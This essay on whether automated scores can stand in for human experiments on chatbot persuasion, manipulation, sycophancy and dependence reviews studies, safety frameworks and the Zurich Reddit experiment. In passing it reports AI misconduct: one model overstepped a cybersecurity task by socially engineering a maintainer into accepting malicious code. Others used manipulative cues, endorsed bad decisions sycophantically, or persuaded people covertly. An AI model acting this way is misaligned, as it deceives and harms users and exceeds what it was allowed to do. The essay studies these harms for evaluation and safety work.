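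Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement can't reply to a voter or keep presenting arguments for fifteen minutes. A four-point poll error could also hide a one- or two-point effect in the other direction.

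Tadepalli also notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns gained a real audience. That report dates from 2024, so the operations used much weaker models than today's.

In one campaign that Tadepalli describes, only 1.7% of the voters who received a text from an AI chatbot replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted 10,000 people would get 170 replies. If those 170 people then moved as much as people did in the overt UBI conversation, by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 36 supporters, or 0.36% of the people it texted. Some of them would probably drift back before the election.

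Few people replied, but between 10% and 20% of those who did stayed in the exchange for an hour or more. Much of that time may have been spent waiting between text messages.

People who worry more about persuasion can accept these numbers and still point out that the texts are cheap. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaign chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, and that one candidate using them was a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as fairly opposed to AI. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry expect AI to bring a revolution, while others consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

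AI persuasion saves campaigns less money than the price of running a chatbot suggests. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) that it costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a campaign still has to pay when it uses a chatbot. Any campaign would welcome the savings, but they wouldn't transform elections.

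More capable models are a better reason for concern. AISI found that two versions of the same leading model, released seven months apart, differed more in persuasiveness than its statistical models predict from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to the study with debaters by arguing that society will have to choose how to use this ability. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that power could flow to the companies that supply the models, since these companies can decide which positions a model will argue for. But a more persuasive model has no effect on people who never discuss the subject with it, and the researchers think that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness.

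It therefore matters how often people bring up politics themselves, because those conversations are closer to the overt experiment than to the covert one. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. Those shares could rise as more people turn to chatbots for news and advice. For now, the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

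## When an automated score can stand in for a human effect

A developer can safely skip an experiment with people only if, for similar past changes to a chatbot, changes in the automated score predicted changes in the same outcome in people. None of the cases described so far meets that condition. The table shows where the score and the effect disagreed in ten of them.

| Case | Score | Human measure | Where agreement broke down | What the score got wrong |
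|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation | Replies with a manipulative cue | Policy beliefs and decisions | Observers to recipients | Level: over three times the cues, no clear extra effect |
| Chen and colleagues, persuasion | Model's guess about whether a reply changed a view | Poster's own report | Judge to recipients | Ranking: 59% correct at best |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Users' ratings | Belief in the theory | Ratings to outcome | Ranking, probably direction |
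| Bean and colleagues, medical advice | Answers without users or with simulated patients | People's own answers | No real user in the test | Level, and which cases were hard |
| Zhou and colleagues, customer service | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | No real user in the test | Level; ranking of chatbots untested |
| She and colleagues, empathy | Judge's ratings | Crowdworkers' ratings | Judge to observers | Level and ranking |
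| Kumar and colleagues, empathy | Experts' ratings, which the judge matched | How heard recipients felt | Observers to recipients | Level; ranking unclear |
| Cheng and colleagues, flattery | Users' ratings | Willingness to make amends | Ratings to outcome | Ranking, possibly direction |
| Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots | Users' ratings | Mental health after a month | Ratings to outcome | Level: higher ratings, no benefit |
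| Velez and colleagues, politics | Effect of one overt conversation | Effect of eight weeks of covert arguments | Study to ordinary use | Level: about ten times too high |

Disagreement between the judge and observers was clearly the main problem in only one of the ten cases, although it is what most validation studies check for. The cases aren't a random sample, so this count is only a rough guide. The evidence that scores can point in the wrong direction is also weaker than it looks, because neither Costello's first experiment nor Cheng's included a neutral conversation for comparison.

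Automated scores differ from measured human effects for four recurring reasons: effects depend on the recipient, simulated users are too cooperative and too similar to one another, judges have beliefs from their training, and a score for a conversation doesn't show how often such conversations happen. No single correction removes the first three, because the size of the error changes with the user, the task and the claim the chatbot is arguing for. The fourth is the easiest to address without an experiment, because a company can count the conversations in its usage logs, though it would still need to know how much each one affects people.

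### Heart drugs that improved the wrong measure

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. Waiting for heart attacks or deaths takes years, so they often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, instead. In the best-known failure, the surrogate was irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack. People who had them were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

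The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It randomly assigned patients whose extra heartbeats had responded to a drug to either stay on that drug or take a placebo. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

The extra beats predicted which patients were in danger, and the drugs suppressed the beats. But this didn't remove the underlying danger, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms. A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome therefore doesn't show that an intervention that improves the surrogate will also improve the outcome.

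The same could happen with empathy scores. Suppose users who receive warmer replies tend to feel better a week later. The chatbot may be warmer to people who describe their problems openly, and those people may recover faster anyway. If so, training the chatbot to write warmer replies would raise its score without helping anyone.

### Testing a score on past changes

Medical researchers now check surrogates by comparing many trials to see whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this idea to chatbots, treating each change to the product, such as a new prompt, as one trial. The developer records how much the change moved the automated score and how much it moved the outcome in an A/B test, a randomised experiment on live users.

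With enough past changes, the developer can estimate the risk that a new change with a given improvement in score will fail to help users. The developer releases the change without an A/B test if that risk is low enough, drops it if the score has fallen so far that a benefit is very unlikely, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

An automated score can leave most changes to a product still needing an A/B test. In Schultzberg's invented example of a customer-support chatbot, changes in the score explain 60% of the variation in the changes in user outcomes, a correlation of 0.77. If the developer limited the risk of a wrong decision to 10%, they could release 14% of changes and drop 6% based on the score alone. The other 80% would still need an A/B test.

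A judge can also agree well with human labels but get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose a new version raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge correctly labels 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is less familiar. It correctly labels 95% of the bad replies from both. The judge would be right about roughly 90% of all replies, yet its scores would show the new version as 0.25 percentage points worse. Scoring more replies would reduce the random error in this estimate but not correct the bias.

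Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Across 183 pairs of headlines, changes in this rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in changes in clicks. The method correctly ruled out relying on the judge, since a headline could have skipped its test only if its rating had risen by 134 points on a 100-point scale.

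The judge was rating clarity, and a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one, so this result doesn't show that judges are bad at predicting clicks. Using an empathy score to predict well-being is similar, because the judge scores one quality and the developer cares about another.

Developers also have to evaluate the score separately for different kinds of changes. If they combine small changes to prompts with replacements of the whole model, the score may seem to predict outcomes just because new models improve both the score and the outcomes. Schultzberg constructs an example in which the score has no predictive value within either of two groups of changes but appears to explain 81% of the variation when the groups are combined. Developers who start skipping A/B tests should keep testing a random selection of the changes they would otherwise release untested, or they won't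 notice if the score stops predicting outcomes.

The main obstacle is a lack of data. Schultzberg simulated developers with 100 to 400 past changes who wanted at most 5% of their releases to be mistakes. Of the developers with 100 past changes, 20% ended up with a rule that exceeded this limit, compared with 6% of those with 400. A large company may have run that many A/B tests on clicks or purchases, but most of the experiments on beliefs and well-being described above compared only two to five versions of a chatbot.

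### Human-like behaviour and people's impressions

In some cases, an automated test agreed with people. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested how often chatbots show 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have a body, expressing feelings or building a relationship with the user.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four chatbots. Each conversation lasted five turns and was about friendship, life coaching, careers or everyday planning. Three judge models from different companies checked every reply for 13 of the 14 behaviours, and a behaviour counted if at least two judges found it. The last behaviour, the use of words such as "I" and "me", needed only a word count.

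For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a test of single replies would have missed many of them. The judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

The researchers then checked whether the automated results matched people's impressions. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to show either many or few human-like behaviours, and confirmed the difference with the automated test. They randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk to one of the two versions for 10 to 20 minutes. On average, people rated the version with more human-like behaviours 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 3.25.

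Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated how far their wording treated it as a person. The difference in these scores between the two conditions was statistically significant but tiny. We calculate from the reported test statistic that a random participant from the more human-like condition would score higher than one from the other condition about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The corresponding figure for the ratings is 71%.

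The test probably worked because the outcome was close to what the judges scored. A chatbot that talks about its childhood will seem more human to almost anyone. The human measures were also impressions of the chatbot, so they were closer to recipient ratings than to measures of change in belief or well-being.

The comparison was also easy, since the researchers had made the two versions as different as they could. It shows that the automated test can detect a large difference and get its direction right. Because people talked to only one model, it doesn't show whether the test could rank four ordinary chatbots correctly.

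### Predicting the results of survey experiments

Language models have done surprisingly well at predicting how a text affects people on average. For a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. In each, researchers randomly assigned people to read different texts and then compared their answers.

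GPT-4 simulated how Americans would answer after reading each text, and the researchers used the difference between the average answers to predict each effect. Across 476 effects from 105,165 participants, predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result in a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 experts.

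The model may have seen the results during training and remembered them, a problem called contamination. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, the final version of Hewitt's study (*Nature*, 2026), reports that the correlations stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. Memory therefore can't be the main explanation for the correlations.

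The predictions were much less accurate about the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 of the main comparisons, for which the correlation was 0.81. They counted a prediction as a match if the data could show that it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the real effect.

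GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects. Predicting that every text had no effect would have matched 72, because many of the measured effects were small. But GPT-4's predictions still contained information about the effects. It matched 16 of the 84 that the prediction of zero missed, compared with about 1.6 expected by chance.

Before rescaling, the average squared error of GPT-4's predictions was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. After Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions using results from the other experiments, it was 66% lower. The ranking was already informative, but the researchers needed human data to correct the size of the predictions.

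A correction that works for one model may not work for the next. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. This information shifted real people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted simulated people's beliefs by only 0.065. Halving the predicted effect, which would have helped with GPT-4, would have made this prediction worse. The researchers singled out this outcome after seeing the results, so it is a reason for caution but not a general finding about newer models.

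Predictions were also less accurate outside the original 70 experiments. The *Nature* paper found lower correlations in 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, though experts did no better. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4's predictions correlated weakly with the results of field experiments and with differences in effects between demographic groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites another project covering 156 psychology and management studies, in which the correlation was only about 0.5. The simulations in that project found significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model.

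### Why averages are easier to predict than individuals

A model can predict a text's average effect from what usually persuades people, even if it can't predict how any particular person will react. Suppose a text raises support for a policy by 4 points out of 100, while individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. One person's answer depends mostly on their history, mood and other opinions. Across two groups of 1,000 people, these individual differences largely cancel out, and the estimated average effect has a standard error of only about 1.1 points.

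Simulations of individuals are worse. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), GPT-4o simulated real people using interviews with them. In economic games, such as deciding how much money to share, the simulated choices correlated with the real people's choices at between 0.03 and 0.12. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, also reports that "digital twins" don't yet reproduce the views of the people they imitate.

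Chen and colleagues asked models whether an argument had changed one particular person's mind, which is much harder than predicting which of two arguments will persuade more people out of a thousand. A judge that fails at the first task could still be useful for the second, which averages over many people. But averaging isn't enough by itself, since Doudkin's simulated participants badly exaggerated a chatbot's average effects and showed little sign of ranking its strategies correctly.

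The effects of a conversation are also harder to predict than those of a fixed text. In a survey experiment, everyone in a group reads the same words, but a chatbot's replies depend on what each person writes. A simulation that gets people's messages wrong therefore also gets the chatbot's replies wrong.

### Combining many scores with a small human sample

When a score can't replace people, it can still make a study with people more precise. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines outcomes from a small human sample with automated scores for a much larger set of conversations. The basic formula for an average is:

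estimate = average human outcome + λ × (average score of the large set − average score of the human sample)

Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot and report an average well-being of 60 out of 100. A judge gives their conversations an average score of 3.6 out of 5, but gives 100,000 other conversations with the same chatbot an average of 3.8. So the 1,000 people happened to have slightly worse conversations than usual. If each extra point of score goes with 5 more points of well-being, λ is about 5, and the corrected estimate is 60 + 5 × 0.2, or 61.

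The judge doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it scores every conversation half a point too high, both average scores rise by half a point and the difference stays the same. If its scores are unrelated to well-being, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the human data.

The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between score and outcome across individual conversations. With unlimited scored conversations, n people give as much precision as n/(1 − r²) people would without the scores.

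| Correlation between score and outcome | What 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 0.37 | 1,159 |
| 0.6 | 1,563 |
| 0.85 | 3,604 |

A weakly correlated score saves few participants, because the saving depends on the square of the correlation. Suh and colleagues found the 0.37 correlation in the table between a model's predictions and users' own ratings of empathy, and scores of that quality would save a developer about one participant in seven. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, that a score explaining half of the variation in outcomes roughly halves the number of people needed.

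Hewitt's correlation of 0.85 describes average effects across experiments, but the formula needs the correlation across individuals, which is usually much lower, so 1,000 people would not be worth 3,604. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. In another application, which used two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

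Better predictions would help, but most of the budget should still go to people. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) plan a $5,000 experiment in which a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. In their invented data, predictions correlate highly with outcomes, at about 0.77 in one group and 0.64 in the other. The best plan is to recruit 970 people instead of 1,000 and spend the remaining $150 on predictions, which gives about as much precision as 1,900 people would without predictions.

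*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* suggests another way to use a limited budget, which is to collect more human ratings for the kinds of items where the judge predicts them poorly. For a chatbot, this might mean oversampling emotional conversations and relying more on the judge for routine ones. The analysis then has to reweight the two groups so that the emotional ones don't count for too much.

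The scored conversations must come from the same population as the human sample. Suppose the developer in the example above used 100,000 conversations with simulated users, who are easier to please, and the judge's average score for these was 4.4. The formula would adjust for the 0.8-point gap as if the human sample had scored low by chance, raising the estimate from 60 to 64. Adding another million simulated conversations would increase the developer's confidence in this estimate without correcting the error.

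The safest approach is to score a large set of real conversations and measure outcomes for a random selection of the users. The full set and the selected users' conversations should involve the same version of the chatbot and the same range of topics. If volunteers differ from ordinary users in known ways, such as age, researchers can reweight the data, but they can't correct for differences they haven't recorded.

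Judge scores are less useful for testing whether a chatbot helps people at all than for comparing two chatbots, because a control group that doesn't talk to the chatbot has no conversations to score. The scores then make only one of the two group averages more precise. Even with a correlation of 0.85, a study with 1,000 people in each group would be only about as precise as one with 1,566 in each group and no judge scores.

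## Which social risks need studies with people

Few developers can afford an experiment for every risk in every version of a model, so they need to know which risks an automated test can settle. Four questions help them decide:

1. Is the harm in what the model does, or in what changes in the person?
2. Does the effect depend on who the person is?
3. Does it build up over time?
4. Has anyone validated a surrogate for it, meaning a score whose past changes predicted changes in the same human outcome?

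The first question matters most. If the harm lies entirely in the model's conduct, a judge can look for that conduct in transcripts, and the developer needs people mainly to check the judge. If the harm is a change in a person, researchers have to measure people unless they have a validated surrogate. The second and third questions draw on Gausen's argument for human experiments and determine whom to recruit and how long to follow them.

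If a model reliably refuses a task, the rest of the test is unnecessary. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, which left little persuasion to measure. An automated test can establish such refusal cheaply, but only for the kinds of prompt it includes.

### Applying the test to six risks

| Risk | Where the harm lies | Depends on the person? | Builds over time? | Validated surrogate? | What to run |
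|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of manipulative tactics | Model's conduct | Partly | Unclear | Not needed | Judge on real conversations, with human checks |
| Success of manipulation | Person | Yes | Possibly | No | Experiment in each high-stakes subject |
| Political persuasion | Person and society | Yes | No sign in eight weeks | No | Experiment with follow-up, plus usage logs |
| Emotional dependence | Person | Yes | Yes | No | Experiment lasting weeks |
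| Sycophantic advice | Both | Yes | Some evidence | Promising, but no | Judge for routine tests, experiments after big changes |
| Misleading help | Both | Yes | Little evidence | No | Fact checks, plus a short experiment |

A chatbot that invents a deadline to rush a customer has wronged them even if they notice and leave. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, and distinguish it from outcome harm, in which the manipulation works and leaves the person worse off. Researchers can find process harm by reading what a model wrote, without a control group. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its task in a cybersecurity test and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

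A developer who wants to know how often users encounter manipulative tactics needs real conversations, because Gemini used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones. The developer also needs people to decide what counts as a borderline case, and experts and laypeople barely agreed on those cases.

Testing whether manipulation succeeds requires studies with people. Akbulut and colleagues reasoned that if manipulation attempts strongly predicted outcomes, counting attempts could serve as a test before release, but their results showed no consistent link. Results in any one of their three topics also didn't predict results in the others well, so a reassuring result for health supplements would be little evidence about investments. They list mental health, companionship and romance as other topics that may need testing, along with personalised techniques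 aimed at vulnerable people.

Political persuasion is harder to classify because changing someone's mind isn't always harmful. A voter who changes sides after hearing accurate arguments about a tax may be better informed. A developer therefore needs a check on whether the arguments are true, an experiment to measure how far they move people, and usage logs to find out how many people encounter them. The experiment should measure actions as well as opinions, because opinions are a poor guide to actions. Gemini, for example, changed what people believed more than what they did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) addresses actions directly.

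Results on persuasion may also go out of date quickly. Tadepalli describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was about as persuasive as people on average. Most of the variation between studies came from the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. An experiment on last year's model is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive this year's model is.

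Emotional dependence is the social risk that most clearly needs a long study. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, neither judges' scores nor users' ratings reliably indicated attachment. A single session would have shown that the chatbot was more engaging but missed the growth in sadness.

Sycophantic advice is the risk for which an automated score comes closest to being enough. A judge can recognise an explicit endorsement of a bad decision, and people who received such endorsements became less willing to apologise. A developer could reasonably use a judge to check that a new version is no more sycophantic than the last. But comparing two versions with opposite instructions doesn't validate the judge across many ordinary changes, and the effects looked weaker when researchers compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. The test conversations also have to resemble what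 users write. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, its researchers found in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is.

Chatbot help can mislead people in two ways. The chatbot can make a false statement, which a fact-checker or an answer key can catch. The user can also misunderstand or overlook a correct answer. This second failure arises in the interaction between the chatbot and the person, and much of the correct information in the medical study by Bean and colleagues was lost this way. Exam questions and simulated patients were poor guides to which cases would confuse people. Experiments on misleading help can be short, because a single bad consultation can lead someone who needs hospital care to stay home.

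The test doesn't help with harms that are severe but rare. Suppose a chatbot leads 1 in 10,000 users to make a dangerous decision. With ten million users, that is 1,000 people. An experiment with 5,000 people in the chatbot group would produce half a case on average, with about a 61% chance of none. If one did occur, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot was responsible. For such harms, developers have to rely on incident reports, usage monitoring and safeguards against the conduct itself.

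### What researchers want from an evaluation

Gausen, who works on the AI Security Institute's Human Influence team, lists five methods roughly in order of the effort they require: tests of whether a model refuses, automated conversations with simulated users, red teaming (experts try to provoke bad behaviour), monitoring of real usage, and randomised experiments. The team considers experiments the gold standard for measuring effects on people's behaviour and psychology. The institute says it has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in total.

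Automated tests still have a large role under this position. Gausen calls them a valuable signal that developers can collect regularly, and the same team has built RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It covers five languages, in both text and speech. Disclosure is part of how a chatbot behaves, so a benchmark suits it well.

The DeepMind researchers also want experiments, but they don't think outcomes alone can settle how manipulative a model is. Suppose one chatbot tries to make people feel guilty and persuades nobody, while another persuades many people with accurate arguments. Evaluators would rank the second as more dangerous if they measured efficacy, but would flag only the first if they measured propensity. Akbulut and colleagues add that measuring attempts is practical because a developer can reliably observe a model's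 behaviour before release, when it can't yet harm users.

Researchers can seldom show that an attempt had no effect, so a safety team can seldom use that as a reason to spend less time on it. The DeepMind policy experiments couldn't rule out that the extra cues changed some minds, and even a small effect could matter across millions of users.

People who build benchmarks value coverage and repeatability. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for retaining users, and PersuSafety tests whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks. *CogManip* covered 13 models and 1,000 scenarios, whereas DeepMind needed 10,101 people to study one model in three subject areas. Breadth is useful because the six models that Zaman and colleagues tested ranked so differently across tasks that a study of any single task could mislead.

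Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their view, so a benchmark can't measure success however many scenarios it has. They are right, but a benchmark could still help researchers choose which models and topics to test with people.

The communication scholars Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that short experiments are valuable but too narrow. Most measure persuasion as a change between two surveys and leave out how people understand the chatbot, whose interests they think it serves and whether they check its claims.

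Their main example is an earlier study by Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot called DebunkBot argued people out of conspiracy theories. The chatbot produced about 1.4 million words of replies from a one-paragraph prompt, and every participant had a different conversation. They argue that an experiment should hold the treatment constant, and that the researchers could not control the treatment in this study.

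Wardle and colleagues also read participants' replies to the chatbot. Some participants resisted because they saw it as naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Others were angry, and the researchers worry that the conversation may have strengthened the beliefs of such participants. An average can hide this effect if most participants' beliefs weaken.

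The variety of the conversations is less of a problem than Wardle and colleagues suggest, because random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the average effect of offering people a particular chatbot. A trial can measure the effect of psychotherapy in the same way, even though no two patients have the same sessions. Random assignment doesn't explain why the chatbot works, so it is hard to predict how a new prompt or a different group of users would change the effect. Angry messages don't prove a backlash, because nobody knows what those participants would have believed without the conversation. Wardle and colleagues recommend adding interviews, close reading of transcripts and longer studies. The experiments by Ibrahim, Kirk and Velez, which lasted three to eight weeks, partly meet the need for longer studies.

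### What European rules ask for

Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Counting manipulative cues can't establish that. An experiment limited to mild outcomes for ethical reasons can't establish it directly either. The word "likely" leaves room to argue from mild effects to serious ones, but the gap between giving up part of a small bonus and losing one's savings is large.

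The EU's general-purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide that developers can use to show that they comply with certain articles of the AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Harmful manipulation is one of the code's four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, published a template for company frameworks based on the code.

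The code has visibly affected OpenAI. The company dropped manipulation from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the policy's tracked categories as biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

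OpenAI included manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework divides the other three risks into capability tiers but has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than evaluations before release.

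OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for the examples it gives: influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A single post from such a campaign may look harmless, and the number of people it reaches can matter more than how well the model argues. But monitoring only shows what people type, so it can't establish what they would have believed without the chatbot. It also works poorly for dependence and flattery, which involve no campaign to detect. OpenAI presents the framework as its summary of how it follows the code, so it evidently thinks it can comply without testing manipulation on people before release.

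### Company thresholds and evidence from people

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company's new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. This harm must go beyond what would happen without generative AI, so it was sensible for the DeepMind experiments to use static information cards as a comparison.

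Yet it is hard to see what experimental result would show that a model had crossed this line. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially". In the policy study, Gemini 3 Pro reversed many more opponents' views than the cards did, but the differences in behaviour were smaller, the stakes were low and each person had only one conversation. Inferring a risk of severe harm from these results requires assumptions about who would use the model, on how many people and for how long. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

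The framework also has a gap at lower levels of harm. Version 3.1 added a second kind of threshold, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set one for weapons and another for models that could undermine human control, but none for manipulation. A chatbot that made many users somewhat more dependent or worse at handling conflict could therefore stay below every threshold. Google DeepMind argues that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. This is a fair reason not to require very costly security for the model, but slow harms are also the ones a single-conversation experiment is least likely to reveal.

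As of July 2026, Anthropic assessed manipulation under the compliance framework it uses to meet regulatory requirements, but not under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, whose thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. OpenAI has made a similar division, which suggests that regulation is a large part of the reason the companies still cover manipulation.

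The companies also differ in the evidence they publish. Google DeepMind released results from tests of Gemini 3 Pro with human participants in November 2025, and the full paper in March 2026 added rates of manipulative cues and more detail on subjects and countries. The influence campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had only simulated targets. The company defines its higher tier of manipulation risk partly by changes in people, so the first question of the test implies that it needs evidence from people.

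Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Linch's persuasive abilities include mass persuasion, capturing attention and building relationships. A one-to-one conversation about a policy tests very little of this.

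## What studies with people cost

To find out whether a chatbot can manipulate people, researchers have to let it try to manipulate participants. They owe those participants honesty and protection from harm, and they have to recruit enough of them to detect an effect that may be very small. In 2025, a University of Zurich team caused an outcry by experimenting on people who didn't know they were in a study.

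### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The Zurich team wanted to know whether AI could change minds on ChangeMyView, the forum whose deltas Chen and colleagues later used to test models. According to Synopsis, a University of Lausanne site, the team posted nearly 1,800 AI-written comments in more than 1,000 threads between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

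The team also used a second AI to go through users' posting histories and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt, in which the team told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although they had done neither.

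The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces their defence that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. A press report archived in the AI Incident Database describes more than a month of argument before the moderators told the forum's users about it in April 2025.

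The Washington Post (2025) reports that the Reddit experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. An ethics committee had reviewed the project and called the experiment "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't legally binding, and the researchers told participants nothing and broke the rules.

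They also changed the study. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* says the committee had approved arguments based on values, but that nobody sought its approval to personalise replies using guesses about each user.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, telling the moderators that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that they apologised. The university promised to investigate and to adopt a stricter review process, in which its committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments.

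Users of this forum had agreed to argue with other people, not to receive tailored replies from a fictitious rape victim. The best argument for the researchers is that these users ask for arguments against their own views, and the comments supplied them. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that even a small risk has to be disclosed in advance.

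Assessing the risk to each participant would miss another harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could work without that trust.

The study produced little scientific knowledge. iAfrica, citing a draft, reports that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. Some of that advantage may have come from false personal testimony rather than better arguments.

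The team could have asked the moderators for help beforehand, which they said they gladly give to researchers. It could also have used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, as OpenAI had already done to test its models' persuasiveness without experimenting on the forum's users.

### What participants have to know

Researchers can tell people they are in a study without revealing the chatbot's instructions. In a study of covert political persuasion, Velez and colleagues told participants how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. The disclosures listed in the paper don't include the topic or the hidden instructions. Review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt, which under US rules means it fell into a category of low-risk research that doesn't need full review.

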